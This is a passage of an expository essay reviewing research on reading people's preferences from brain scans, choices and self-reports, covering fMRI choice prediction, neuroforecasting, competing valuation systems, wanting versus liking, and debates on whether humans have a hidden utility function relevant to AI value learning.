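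Smith and colleagues recruited 35 people who had not eaten for four hours, and excluded eight who moved their heads too much. In the scanner, each person saw pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. To make them care about the pictures, the researchers told them they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods later. After the scan, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to choose between pairs of the snacks. There was a 50% chance that one of these choices would decide what they ate.

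For each pair, the researchers picked one snack at random as the target and modelled the probability that the person chose it as

exp(γ₀ + γ·D) / (1 + exp(γ₀ + γ·D)).

D lists how much more each small block of brain tissue responded to the target than to the other snack, and γ gives each block a weight. Suppose γ₀ is 0 and only two blocks have nonzero weights, 0.5 and 1. If their responses were stronger for the target by 0.8 and 0.6, γ·D is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1, and the probability is 73%.

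Each brain had about 45,000 blocks, and the researchers fitted each model to only 48 choices. With so many blocks, some will match the choices by chance, and a model that relies on them will fail on new choices. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by penalising large weights, which set most weights to zero. They then tested each model on the two pairs they had left out, and repeated the process until they had predicted all 50 of a person's choices.

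Smith and colleagues had at first made the mistake of using the same snack in several pairs. The first ten people chose from 200 such pairs, and the models were right well over 80% of the time, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. Among 45,000 blocks, one probably happened to respond only to crisps and another only to apples. If the person chose crisps over biscuits and biscuits over apples, the model could give the crisps block a high weight and the apples block a low one. It would then correctly predict a choice of crisps over apples without having measured how much the person liked either. Witkowski and colleagues' results suggest that such responses need not be accidental.

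For the remaining 17 people, each snack appeared in only one pair, so the model always had to predict choices between snacks for which it had no choice data. The success rate fell to 61.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| | Nine people | Other eight | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 68.2% | 53.5% | 61.3% |
| Success rate the models expected | 72.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Rise in actual success for each 10-point rise in predicted probability | about 8 points | none | not given |

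The models did significantly better than guessing for nine people. The expected success rate is the average probability that the models assigned to the snack they predicted. If those probabilities were accurate, the actual success rate would match it, and for these nine people it came fairly close. The predictions with the highest probabilities averaged 92.7%, and 84.4% of them were right. Those with the lowest averaged 53.8%, and 56.7% were right. For the other eight people, the models assigned similarly high probabilities but did little better than guessing.

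The 68.2% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers picked these nine people by their results. The best estimate for a new person is 61.3%. Even if that were everyone's true rate, luck would typically spread the results of 17 people with 50 choices each from about 49% to 74%. The actual range was 44% to 76%. The last row of the table is better evidence that the two groups really differed, since picking people by their overall success wouldn't by itself make the models' confidence more informative. Smith and colleagues could not explain the difference, which was unrelated to head movement, how much people's likings varied, or how quickly they answered occasional questions about the pictures.

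The model also did worse when it used only the ventral striatum and the vmPFC. Smith and colleagues point out that the signal from these areas is noisy, and that attention and arousal also rise with value, so activity elsewhere can help to predict choices. Using that activity is fine if the aim is prediction, but it means that accurate predictions support only the evidential claim.

Predicting group averages was easier. Smith and colleagues averaged the brain responses of all 27 people to each snack, and predicted whether its average liking rating would be in the top half. They were right for 73% of the snacks. When they predicted the ratings themselves, the predictions accounted for 20% of the variation. They also used a model from one group of people to predict another group's ratings of new snacks, with moderate success.

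### Comparing the success rates

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2011 experiment in which Levy and colleagues scanned people while they looked at 20 goods, including DVDs and stationery. Afterwards, the participants chose between every pair of goods twice. The researchers could correctly predict 56% of the choices by assuming that each person would choose whichever good had produced more activity in the brain's value areas. For the goods whose responses were furthest apart, they could correctly predict 83%.

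Smith and colleagues did slightly better overall on a task that was probably harder. Levy's volunteers had to make a purchase decision about the same goods every few trials, so they may have been thinking about buying even when they were only looking. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy. One of the brain areas most useful for prediction was involved in vision, so the scans may have picked up what the packages looked like.

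Tusche and colleagues reported a success rate of over 75% in 2010, but the choices they predicted were hypothetical. Smith and colleagues also note that neither Tusche's nor Levy's team tested its predictions on options that were new to the model. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Tusche's team had a better way to measure preferences.

Scans of hypothetical choices may still be useful. In 2011, Kang and colleagues found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum followed value during both real and hypothetical choices. This suggests that the brain values options similarly in both cases, but it doesn't show that a scan can correct for people's tendency to overstate what they would pay. Suppose a shopper always says she would pay 50% more than she really would, so she says £30 for a coat when she would pay £20. Her stated and real payments are perfectly correlated across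 goods, so a brain signal that follows one also follows the other. Researchers could work out from the signal that she would pay £20 for the coat only if they knew how strong the signal is for goods that she actually pays £20 for.

### Do scans add anything to asking?

Smith and colleagues did not test whether scans predict choices better than people's own reports. They did ask people to rate each snack after choosing, and people had chosen the snack they rated higher about 85% to 90% of the time. The ratings matched choices far more often than the scan-based predictions did, but the comparison is unfair because people may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

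Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, compared predictions from scans and ratings. They scanned 30 people, each with $5, as they decided whether to fund film projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One decision, picked at random, counted for real. People's ratings of the projects predicted their own decisions with 86.4% accuracy. Activity in several chosen brain areas predicted them with 57.8% accuracy, even though it was recorded when people were about to decide. Ratings and scans together reached 85.7%, so the scans added nothing. Here too, people gave their ratings after deciding. A fairer test would collect the ratings first, but the difference in accuracy to overcome is large.

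Webb and colleagues found better evidence that scans can improve predictions. When they reanalysed Levy's data, the scans predicted choices barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings. But a model that used all of these did better than the scans alone or the prices and ratings alone, so the scans seem to have contained some information that the prices and ratings lacked. The comparison is limited because Webb and colleagues tested the predictions on the same choices they had used to fit the models. Prices and quality ratings are also easier to improve on than a person's own report of how much they want something.

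### Noise in the measurement

Poor predictions could mean that the brain areas in question contain little information about preferences, or that scanners measure it badly. Webb and colleagues argue that measurement error matters a great deal. Their model starts from random utility, a standard approach in economics to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. In one version, the utility of option i on a given occasion is

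uᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ,

where vᵢ is a fixed core value and εᵢ is random noise. The person chooses the option with the higher u, so close values lead to more switching. The rival version has no fixed values, only an ordering that varies between occasions, as in Yu and colleagues' test of transitivity. Only the first version leaves a stable value for a scanner to find.

Levy's volunteers switched their choice in 9.3% of the pairs when they saw them again. Bigger differences between two brain responses predicted the choice better, as we would expect if people had core values. Evidence from gambles supports this idea less. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which most people sometimes changed their choice between the same two gambles. How likely they were to switch was not significantly related to the gap in estimated expected utility between the gambles.

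A scanner adds an error of its own, μ, so that

measured activity = actual activity + μ.

This does little harm when researchers ask how activity depends on value, since the error only makes their estimates less precise. It does more harm when they ask how choices depend on activity, because the error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In a simple linear model, the estimated strength of the relationship is the true strength multiplied by

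variance of actual activity / (variance of actual activity + variance of μ).

Suppose a one-unit rise in actual brain activity makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to choose a snack. If the measurement error has three times the variance of the actual activity, the researcher will find a rise of only 5 points per unit of measured activity.

Webb and colleagues found what they call a startling degree of measurement error in Levy's data, and their model can partly correct for it. The correction gives a better estimate of how strongly brain activity and choice are related in general, but it can't remove the error from one person's response to one snack. If our shopper's brain responds slightly more to crisps than to fruit in a single scan, the difference may well be noise. The relatively low success rates are therefore strong evidence against using current scans to overrule what somebody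 says, though only weak evidence that the brain has no value signal. Repeated scans of the same person may also disagree.

### Forecasting what other people will choose

Scans have done better against ratings at forecasting the choices of large groups. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists studies that used activity in the ventral striatum to forecast the popularity of songs and online videos, the success of requests for small loans and the effectiveness of advertisements.

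The Kickstarter study by Genevsky and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between brain scans and people's own ratings and choices. Half of the 36 projects later raised enough money online. Forecasts based on the volunteers' ratings and choices were 52.9% accurate, barely better than guessing, while those based on the scans were 59.1% accurate. In a second study with 32 people and 36 other projects, the figures were 55.8% and 61.1%. A separate whole-brain analysis of the first study reached 67%. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, helped to predict the online outcomes, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict only the volunteers' own decisions.

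The scans' advantage over ratings and choices was about six percentage points in the first study and five in the second, or about two projects out of 36. The kind of picture that went with a project mattered more. In the first study, 83% of the projects with a picture of people reached their target, compared with 50% of those with a picture of text and 17% of those with a picture of a place. Someone who predicted that the projects with pictures of people would succeed and those with pictures of places would fail, and guessed on the rest, would have been right about 72% of the time. Nobody knew this rule in advance, and activity in the nucleus accumbens still helped to forecast the outcomes after the researchers allowed for the kind of picture. But the rule shows how much forecasts could improve on ratings without a scanner.

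Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation for why scans might forecast a crowd's choices better than the volunteers' own choices do. They divide the utility of an option for a person into two parts:

utility = shared value + individual value.

A person's total value for a project is the sum of a shared value, which is the same for everyone, and an individual value, which varies from person to person. Suppose two film projects have shared values of 6 and 4. One volunteer dislikes the subject of the first film and knows the town in the second, so her individual values are −3 and +1. Her totals are 3 and 5, so she funds the second film. If individual values average to zero across the public, the first film will raise more money. A brain signal that followed only the shared value would correctly predict which film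 raises more money, but it would mispredict the volunteer's choice.

Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the nucleus accumbens responds early and mostly to the shared part, while the medial prefrontal cortex brings in individual considerations. They tested this with scans from earlier studies of Kickstarter projects (32 people in the final analysis) and online videos (33 people). They then asked 2,956 people online to choose between the projects, and asked 992 others whether they wanted to keep watching the videos. The table shows how much of the variation in the online groups' preferences each measure accounted for.

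| Online group | Volunteers' choices | Volunteers' scans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Projects, quarter most like the volunteers | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Projects, quarter least like the volunteers | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Videos, quarter most like the volunteers | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, quarter least like the volunteers | 4% | 23% | 27% |

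For the projects, the volunteers' choices were much less useful for forecasting what people of different ages and backgrounds would choose, but their scans were about as useful as before. Responses in the nucleus accumbens also varied less between volunteers than those in the medial prefrontal cortex. Both results fit the explanation. About 20 to 25 volunteers were enough for a reliable forecast.

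The comparison favours the scans a little, because the scan model used activity from two brain areas, while the behavioural model used only choices. In the project study, after a penalty for the extra measure, the volunteers' choices forecast the preferences of the people most like them slightly better than the scans did. The researchers also didn't compare the scans with ratings. The online groups were a poor stand-in for the real markets, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 and 0.24 with outcomes on the actual websites.

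If Genevsky and colleagues are right, these forecasts are poor evidence that a scan can show what a particular person prefers. The signal predicts what will be popular because it leaves out much of what makes people's preferences differ. A film-maker could use it to predict which project will be popular, but it wouldn't show whether our shopper, unlike most people, would rather have the fruit.

Brain activity may also contain information that people don't act on. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, scanned 34 people in one experiment and 39 in another while they made investment choices. Activity in the anterior insula forecast when a stock's price would change direction, even when the volunteers' choices and standard indicators did not. However, the finding concerns the market and doesn't show what the volunteers wanted.

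### Using scans to keep reports honest

Scans might be more useful as a check on what people say than as a replacement for it. Suppose neighbours want to split the cost of street lighting according to how much each values it. Anyone who values it highly can save money by claiming not to care, as long as the others pay anyway. If enough people do this, the lights don't get installed, even though everyone would have gained from them.

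In 2009, Krajbich and colleagues tackled this problem in a laboratory game. They used brain scans to classify people as placing a high or low value on a public good, then based each person's payment on both the scan and the person's own report. Webb and colleagues give the accuracy of the classification as 60%. A simplified version of the scheme shows why even such low accuracy can be enough.

Suppose a neighbour can save £5 by lying about her value, and has to pay a fine of £30 if her report and her scan disagree. If she is honest, they disagree 40% of the time, so she pays £12 in fines on average. If she lies, they disagree 60% of the time, and she pays £18. Lying saves her £5 but costs her £6 more in fines, so honesty is cheaper. The organisers can also give everyone £12 at the start, so that honest people lose nothing on average. More generally, if the scan is right with probability a,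 the fine F deters a lie that saves an amount g when

F × (2a − 1) > g.

At 60% accuracy, the fine has to be more than five times what the liar would save. At 50%, no fine is large enough, because the scan contains no information.

Under this scheme, an honest neighbour still has a 40% chance of paying the fine, so someone who dislikes risk might refuse to take part. The scheme also works only if people cannot control their brain activity well enough to distort the scan. More importantly for hidden preferences, it assumes that people know what the lighting is worth to them and are tempted to hide it. The scan gives them a reason to report a preference they already know about, but doesn't reveal one they are unaware of.

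Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, propose a more ambitious use of scans. They want to infer preferences and beliefs from prediction errors in the ventral striatum as well as from choices. If winning nothing has a value of 0, and a person expects to win a prize of value u with probability p, the error when she wins is

u − pu = (1 − p)u.

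If a person wins a prize worth 10 to her that she was 80% sure of winning, the prediction error is 2. The error is also 2 if she wins a prize worth 4 that she was 50% sure of winning. Researchers therefore need to know what she believed, as well as the error, to infer which prize she values more. In an experiment by Bucher and colleagues, people watch a wheel of fortune that gradually reveals the chance of winning $25 or $50. At a random moment, they say what chance of winning $50 would be just as good as the current gamble. In a pilot study without scans, 55 people's answers closely followed the true chances when the prizes were the same. When the team presented the project in 2022, they were still collecting the scans needed to test whether preferences inferred from the striatum match those inferred from choices.

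## Experiments on conflict between the brain's valuation systems

Many neuroscientists think the brain values options in several ways that can disagree, though most research on value signals treats it as giving an option one value at a time. A model-based system predicts what each action will lead to and values the action by how good that outcome would be now. A model-free system values an action by how rewarding it has been before, without predicting its outcome. A Pavlovian system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from threats. Our shopper might plan to buy fruit because she expects to feel better afterwards, reach for crisps because she usually does, and be drawn to an open packet on the counter. A single choice or scan may then reflect whichever system prevailed at that moment, and be a poor guide to what she would choose under other conditions.

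### Working for unwanted food

Psychologists distinguish model-based from model-free behaviour with a procedure called devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. When they return the rat to the lever, they deliver no food, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing brings something unpleasant. If it presses less, it must have combined its knowledge that the lever brings this food with its knowledge that it no longer wants the food, which makes the behaviour model-based. The behaviour is model-free if the rat presses as much as before, because it is still acting on the value that pressing had before the food was devalued.

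The model-based value of an action a is

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a) u(o),

where P(o|a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and u(o) is how much the animal values that outcome now. Suppose pressing brings food 80% of the time, and the food is worth 1 to the hungry rat but −1 once it associates the food with illness. The model-based value of pressing drops at once from 0.8 to −0.8. The model-free value is just a stored number. It also stood at 0.8 after training, and it stays there until the rat presses again and gets a disappointing result.

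With moderate training, rats usually press less after devaluation, but after much longer training they often keep pressing. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes this insensitivity to the outcome's value as a hallmark of habit. The patients with vmPFC damage failed a similar test when they kept choosing pictures linked to a food they had eaten their fill of. In economic terms, the overtrained rat reveals a preference for the food by working for it, even though it would leave the food uneaten. Choices with real consequences can therefore be a poor guide to what an animal wants, which gives some hope of finding a truer preference in the brain.

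### Chasing food that moves away

Pavlovian approach is hard to spot in ordinary life because walking towards food is usually the best way to get it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, four days old at the start, in a narrow runway where a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so the gap grew by a centimetre for every centimetre they walked towards the cup and shrank by a centimetre for every centimetre they walked away. These chicks could eat only by walking away from the food. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual.

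Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. The chicks that had to walk away reached the food on 22% of trials when their whole surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35% when only the cup moved. The other chicks succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials. With the motor off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the failures didn't come from weakness or lack of interest.

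One chick found a way round the problem. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, watching a piece of shiny tape on the wall above the cup, and lowered its head only when it was level with the tape. It got the food in 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

Hershberger concluded that an animal acts to bring about a perception it intends, here a food cup that looks larger, and that its muscles follow automatically. He did not describe this as a Pavlovian system, but the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan later used the chicks as an example of Pavlovian approach. On both interpretations, the chicks approached food regardless of the result. It's less clear that they did so despite knowing better, because chicks with so little experience of walking may never have learned how the runway worked.

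A task for children described in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) provides an example of conflict between the valuation systems. A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats from whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule.

### Two kinds of learning in one task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which model-based and model-free learning produce different patterns in the same person's choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen the other 30%, and the other symbol did the reverse. On either screen, they then chose between two more symbols,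 each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

The most informative rounds combine a rare transition with a win. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on blue, which is the less likely result of that choice, and wins. Model-free learning makes her more likely to choose left again because left was followed by a win, whereas model-based learning makes her more likely to choose right because right leads to blue more often.

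To put numbers on this, suppose that all her estimates start at 0.4 and that a win moves an estimate halfway to 1. The model-free value of left rises to 0.7, and the value of the blue screen also rises to 0.7. The model-based value of left is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that of right is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61. Daw and colleagues allowed for a mixture,

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value,

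and estimated the weight w for each person.

| | Value of left | Value of right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free only (w = 0) | 0.70 | 0.40 | Left |
| Mixture with w = 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Left |
| Mixture with w = 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Right |
| Model-based only (w = 1) | 0.49 | 0.61 | Right |

The median weight was 0.39. A win generally made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. People varied considerably in how much they relied on each kind of learning.

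Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants, expecting prediction errors in the ventral striatum to reflect only model-free learning. The signal reflected both model-free and model-based learning, and it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. The vmPFC showed a similar but weaker mixture. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner. Their result makes it harder to read a purely model-based preference from a scan, since the areas that researchers usually measure seem to reflect both kinds of learning.

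### Misunderstood instructions and blind habits

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare were using a similar task to study habits when they noticed effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain. As they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they decided that people had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract instructions with stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, that explained the rare transitions.

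The change had a large effect. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), reports median model-based weights of 0.76 and 0.79 for the two stories, with 45 participants in total. The median was 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) simulated agents that were purely model-based but misunderstood the task. One learned quickly after common transitions and slowly after rare ones, as a person might who dismissed rare transitions as flukes. A win after a common transition made this agent much more likely to repeat its first choice, but a win after a rare transition made it only slightly less likely. On average, it was therefore more likely to repeat its first choice after a win, so the standard analysis wrongly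 classified it as partly model-free. The analysis made the same error with another agent, which believed that one of the symbols in the first choice was unlucky. Hare and Feher da Silva conclude that people who understand the task show little, if any, simple model-free influence.

Misunderstanding probably explains much of the model-free influence in the original task, but not all of it. *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023) confirms that better instructions make choices more model-based, but reports that winning still encouraged people to repeat their first choice. This effect was stronger when it was easier to link a symbol with a particular response. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), people with alcohol use disorder also heard a detailed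 story, and their average model-based weight was 0.63.

The remaining behaviour may not involve values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three actions went with each picture. With only two or three pictures to learn, they avoided mistakes they had already made. With six, they mostly stopped avoiding them, and in two datasets they came to repeat old mistakes more often than they made new ones. A model-free learner would lower the value of an action each time it failed, so it should get better at avoiding that mistake.

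Collins found that a combination of two processes fitted the data better. Working memory tracks what succeeded and what failed, but holds only a few items. A slower habit process strengthens the link between a picture and an action each time the person takes that action, whether or not it succeeds. Habit alone would learn nothing useful, but working memory leads people to the right actions often enough for those actions to become habits, and the result looks much like learned value. The tasks were simple ones with pictures and buttons, so model-free values may still matter elsewhere. If Collins is right about everyday habits too, the shopper who reaches for her usual crisps is just repeating a past action, and has no second valuation that competes with her plan to buy fruit.

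Researchers still distinguish between the systems. For instance, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people learn from their surroundings when to plan and when to repeat what worked. But separate systems may not be necessary to explain the behaviour. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) describes one simulated learner that reproduced several habitual and Pavlovian effects, though in a simplified environment. There is good evidence that animals and people sometimes plan and sometimes repeat an action or approach something without planning, but much weaker evidence for three separate systems, each with its own values.

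### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking a reward, which is the pleasure of having it, from "wanting" it, which is the pull of the reward or of a cue that predicts it. "Wanting" differs from a considered desire because it can draw someone towards a thing they haven't judged worth having. Berridge also calls it incentive salience, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) he traces the concept to the idea that a cue's pull depends on the state of the body. For example, the smell of food attracts a hungry person more than a full one.

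Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested how quickly a cue's pull can change. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. When one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

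After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went up to it on its first appearance and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had no effect and they had always found the salt disgusting. The other two levers became no more attractive. Once the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

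Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which the pull of a cue, leaving aside any later rewards, is

r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents its present state. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If r is −2 and a lack of salt raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm is about 3 and the pull becomes +1. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, so κ must depend on which reward a cue predicts.

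A stored model-free value can't explain this, because every experience of the salt lever had been bad. Ordinary planning doesn't explain it well either, because in earlier experiments cited by Robinson and Berridge, rats that lacked salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the salt study with one of these experiments, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, because the two seem to contradict each other. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the sight of the lever made the difference, because it reminded the rats of saltiness and their brains then recalculated how attractive saltiness was. In this case, a Pavlovian response reflected what the animal needed sooner than its deliberate choices did.

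The salt experiment shows that an animal can want something it has never liked, but the rats did like the salt when they tasted it again, so it doesn't show that an animal can want something it won't like. They showed signs of enjoyment, licking their paws and sticking out their tongues, about forty times as much as on any earlier day. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching change in the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons in rats' midbrains normally fell below its resting level at the taste of salt, but in rats that lacked salt, these neurons responded to it more strongly than they had to sugar.

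The main case for wanting without liking comes from addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that dopamine systems produce the wanting of drugs but not the pleasure. In some people, repeated drug use makes these systems more sensitive, so wanting grows while liking does not. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), the urge to take a drug can last for years after someone stops, even if they enjoy the drug less than they used to. Rolls separates wanting from liking less sharply. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify rewards as goals, and that the same goal explains both the effort to get a reward and the emotion on receiving it.

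If Berridge is right, a strong "want" signal in the brain is weak evidence of a hidden preference. Someone who is giving up cigarettes may feel a strong pull at the sight of a packet, get little pleasure from smoking, and wish the pull would go away. A scan of her ventral striatum might detect the pull accurately, but it would not show that she secretly prefers to smoke.

### A hidden utility function

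In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) described a debate over whether the brain's valuation systems produce conflicting valuations or feed into a single final one, and he leaned towards the second view. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser (2012) used Dayan's account of the three systems to suggest that conflict between them might explain why people don't seem to have utility functions.

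Suppose the shopper's planning gives an apple a value of 3, biscuits 2 and crisps 1. She picks the apple over biscuits and biscuits over crisps. Then she chooses between an apple and an open packet of crisps, and the smell adds 3 to the value of the crisps. She takes the crisps, so her choices form a cycle. Without the smell, her choices would fit a utility function.

Muehlhauser suggested that the model-based system might contain such a function and that the other two systems obscure it. Planning every choice would take too much computation, so animals evolved methods that need less computation but often give the wrong answer. He thought he might, on reflection, accept a further developed version of the model-based preferences as his own values and reject the rest. That would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people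 would want if they knew more and had thought further.

He cautioned that nobody knew how the systems interact, how their outputs combine into a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. In the discussion below the post, he called the result "extremely weak and preliminary" and agreed that it might prove irrelevant to Yudkowsky's proposal. He had raised a related doubt in 2011, in *Do Humans Want Things?*, because neurons seem to encode value relative to a reference point.

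The proposal works best for cases like the overtrained rat. No part of the rat values the spoiled food, and its pressing reflects out-of-date information, so ignoring the habit doesn't leave out anything the rat values. Dayan allows that all three systems might serve the same utilities for outcomes and still recommend different actions. In that case the model-based system would be the best guide to what the animal values, though the other two systems would share those values.

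This explanation works less well for the choices that led economists to doubt that people have utility functions. Many of those choices are between gambles that people read about once and think over, so they have no habit to fall back on and nothing in front of them to approach. The flat-hunter who compares rents first, and sizes only if the rents are close, also ends up with cyclic preferences through careful comparison. If people are mainly model-based when they understand a task, as Hare and Feher da Silva argue, then even less of their inconsistency can come from the other two systems, and the rest would have to come from the planning itself.

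Planning also depends on beliefs, which can be wrong. Someone who thinks a symbol is unlucky will avoid it even if she likes everything it leads to. To find her preferences, an observer would have to separate how much she values each outcome from how likely she thinks it is. The striatal signal in the two-step task does not separate the two.

### Love, friendship and where goals come from

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it was so convenient. Keeping only the coherent part would make the problem much easier, but he warned that someone would then point out that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" He compared the temptation to how people often respond to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which saving several people from a runaway train means sacrificing one. They want to say there must be another way to stop the train.

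One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued for taking the worry seriously because natural selection acted on the systems' combined output, so no single system had to get the values right. Suppose planning gives helping a friend a value of 5, and a built-in response to a friend in distress has always added 15, for a total of 20. Without the built-in response, a person would abandon a friend for anything worth more than 5. Another reader suspected that moral restraint works the same way. Counting lives alone might justify killing a million people to save a million and ten, and an aversion to the act itself may stop us.

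These are thought experiments, and the evidence about the three systems comes mostly from experiments with food, levers and small sums of money. People also plan around those they love. Someone who saves for a year to visit a friend abroad is pursuing a model-based goal, so friendship must involve the model-based system at least partly. But her planning doesn't explain why the friend matters to her.

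The brain's model-based system can predict that a lever brings salt, but the prediction alone doesn't make salt good or bad. In the experiments on incentive learning, rats seem to have updated salt's value as a goal only by tasting it when they needed it. Byrnes's general theory of where goals come from divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and an older steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate. In this theory, the steering circuits determine what is rewarding, and the rest of the brain learns to predict and pursue it.

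A later comment on Muehlhauser's post applies this theory to his three systems, placing model-based planning in the learning part and identifying the Pavlovian system with the steering part. On this view, values start outside the system that Muehlhauser wanted to keep, much as Yudkowsky feared. A utility function copied from the model-based system would therefore soon go out of date. For example, a planner that had only ever found salt disgusting would keep avoiding it even when the body lacked salt, because it wouldn't have the circuits that make salt attractive at such times. The innate origin of values doesn't make every Pavlovian impulse worth following, though, since a goal can begin with an innate reward and later become part of someone's considered plans.

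### What one number leaves out

Even a complete and up-to-date utility function might be the wrong thing to look for. Sotala argues that such functions deal badly with inner conflict. His example, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. An observer would assign the drug a high utility based on the addict's choices and a low one based only on the addict's considered plans, but neither number would show that the addict is in conflict.

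A defender of utility functions could apply them to outcomes that include the craving itself. The addict might give 10 to a life without the craving, 4 to resisting it and 2 to giving in. That ranking is consistent and captures the wish to be rid of the craving, but it leaves out the pull that makes quitting hard. Counting only one of the conflicting motives seems harmless for the children who point at the larger tray, because we can be fairly sure that they want more treats. It is more contentious when someone's plans conflict with their affections, because there is some reason to think that each reflects what the person really wants.

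Sotala also objects that a utility function ignores the difference between wanting and liking. He proposes that human values are concepts built from situations that were rewarding in the past, and that the good or bad feelings attached to these concepts carry much of their value. He gives more weight to liking than to wanting, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

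Muehlhauser and Sotala would both discount the smoker's craving. They could disagree about a man who visits his bad-tempered father every week, takes no pleasure in it, and on reflection thinks he should keep going. Under Muehlhauser's proposal, the man values the visits because they follow from his considered plans. Under Sotala's, he values them only if the idea of being a good son feels good to him.

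## How accurate and stable verbal reports are, compared with choices and scans

Both proposals depend on the man's reports about himself, because nobody else knows what he thinks on reflection or how the idea of being a good son feels to him. Psychologists have doubted such reports for decades. People can be wrong about what they prefer, how strongly they prefer it and why they chose it. The evidence against reports is strongest when people report reasons or amounts of money, and weaker when they report the preferences themselves.

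### Mistaken reasons and exaggerated prices

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would make them, so an outsider could explain those choices just as well.

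The shoppers who chose among identical stockings were wrong about what had influenced them, but they had no real preference to misreport. Someone who can't explain why she likes crisps may still be right that she likes them.

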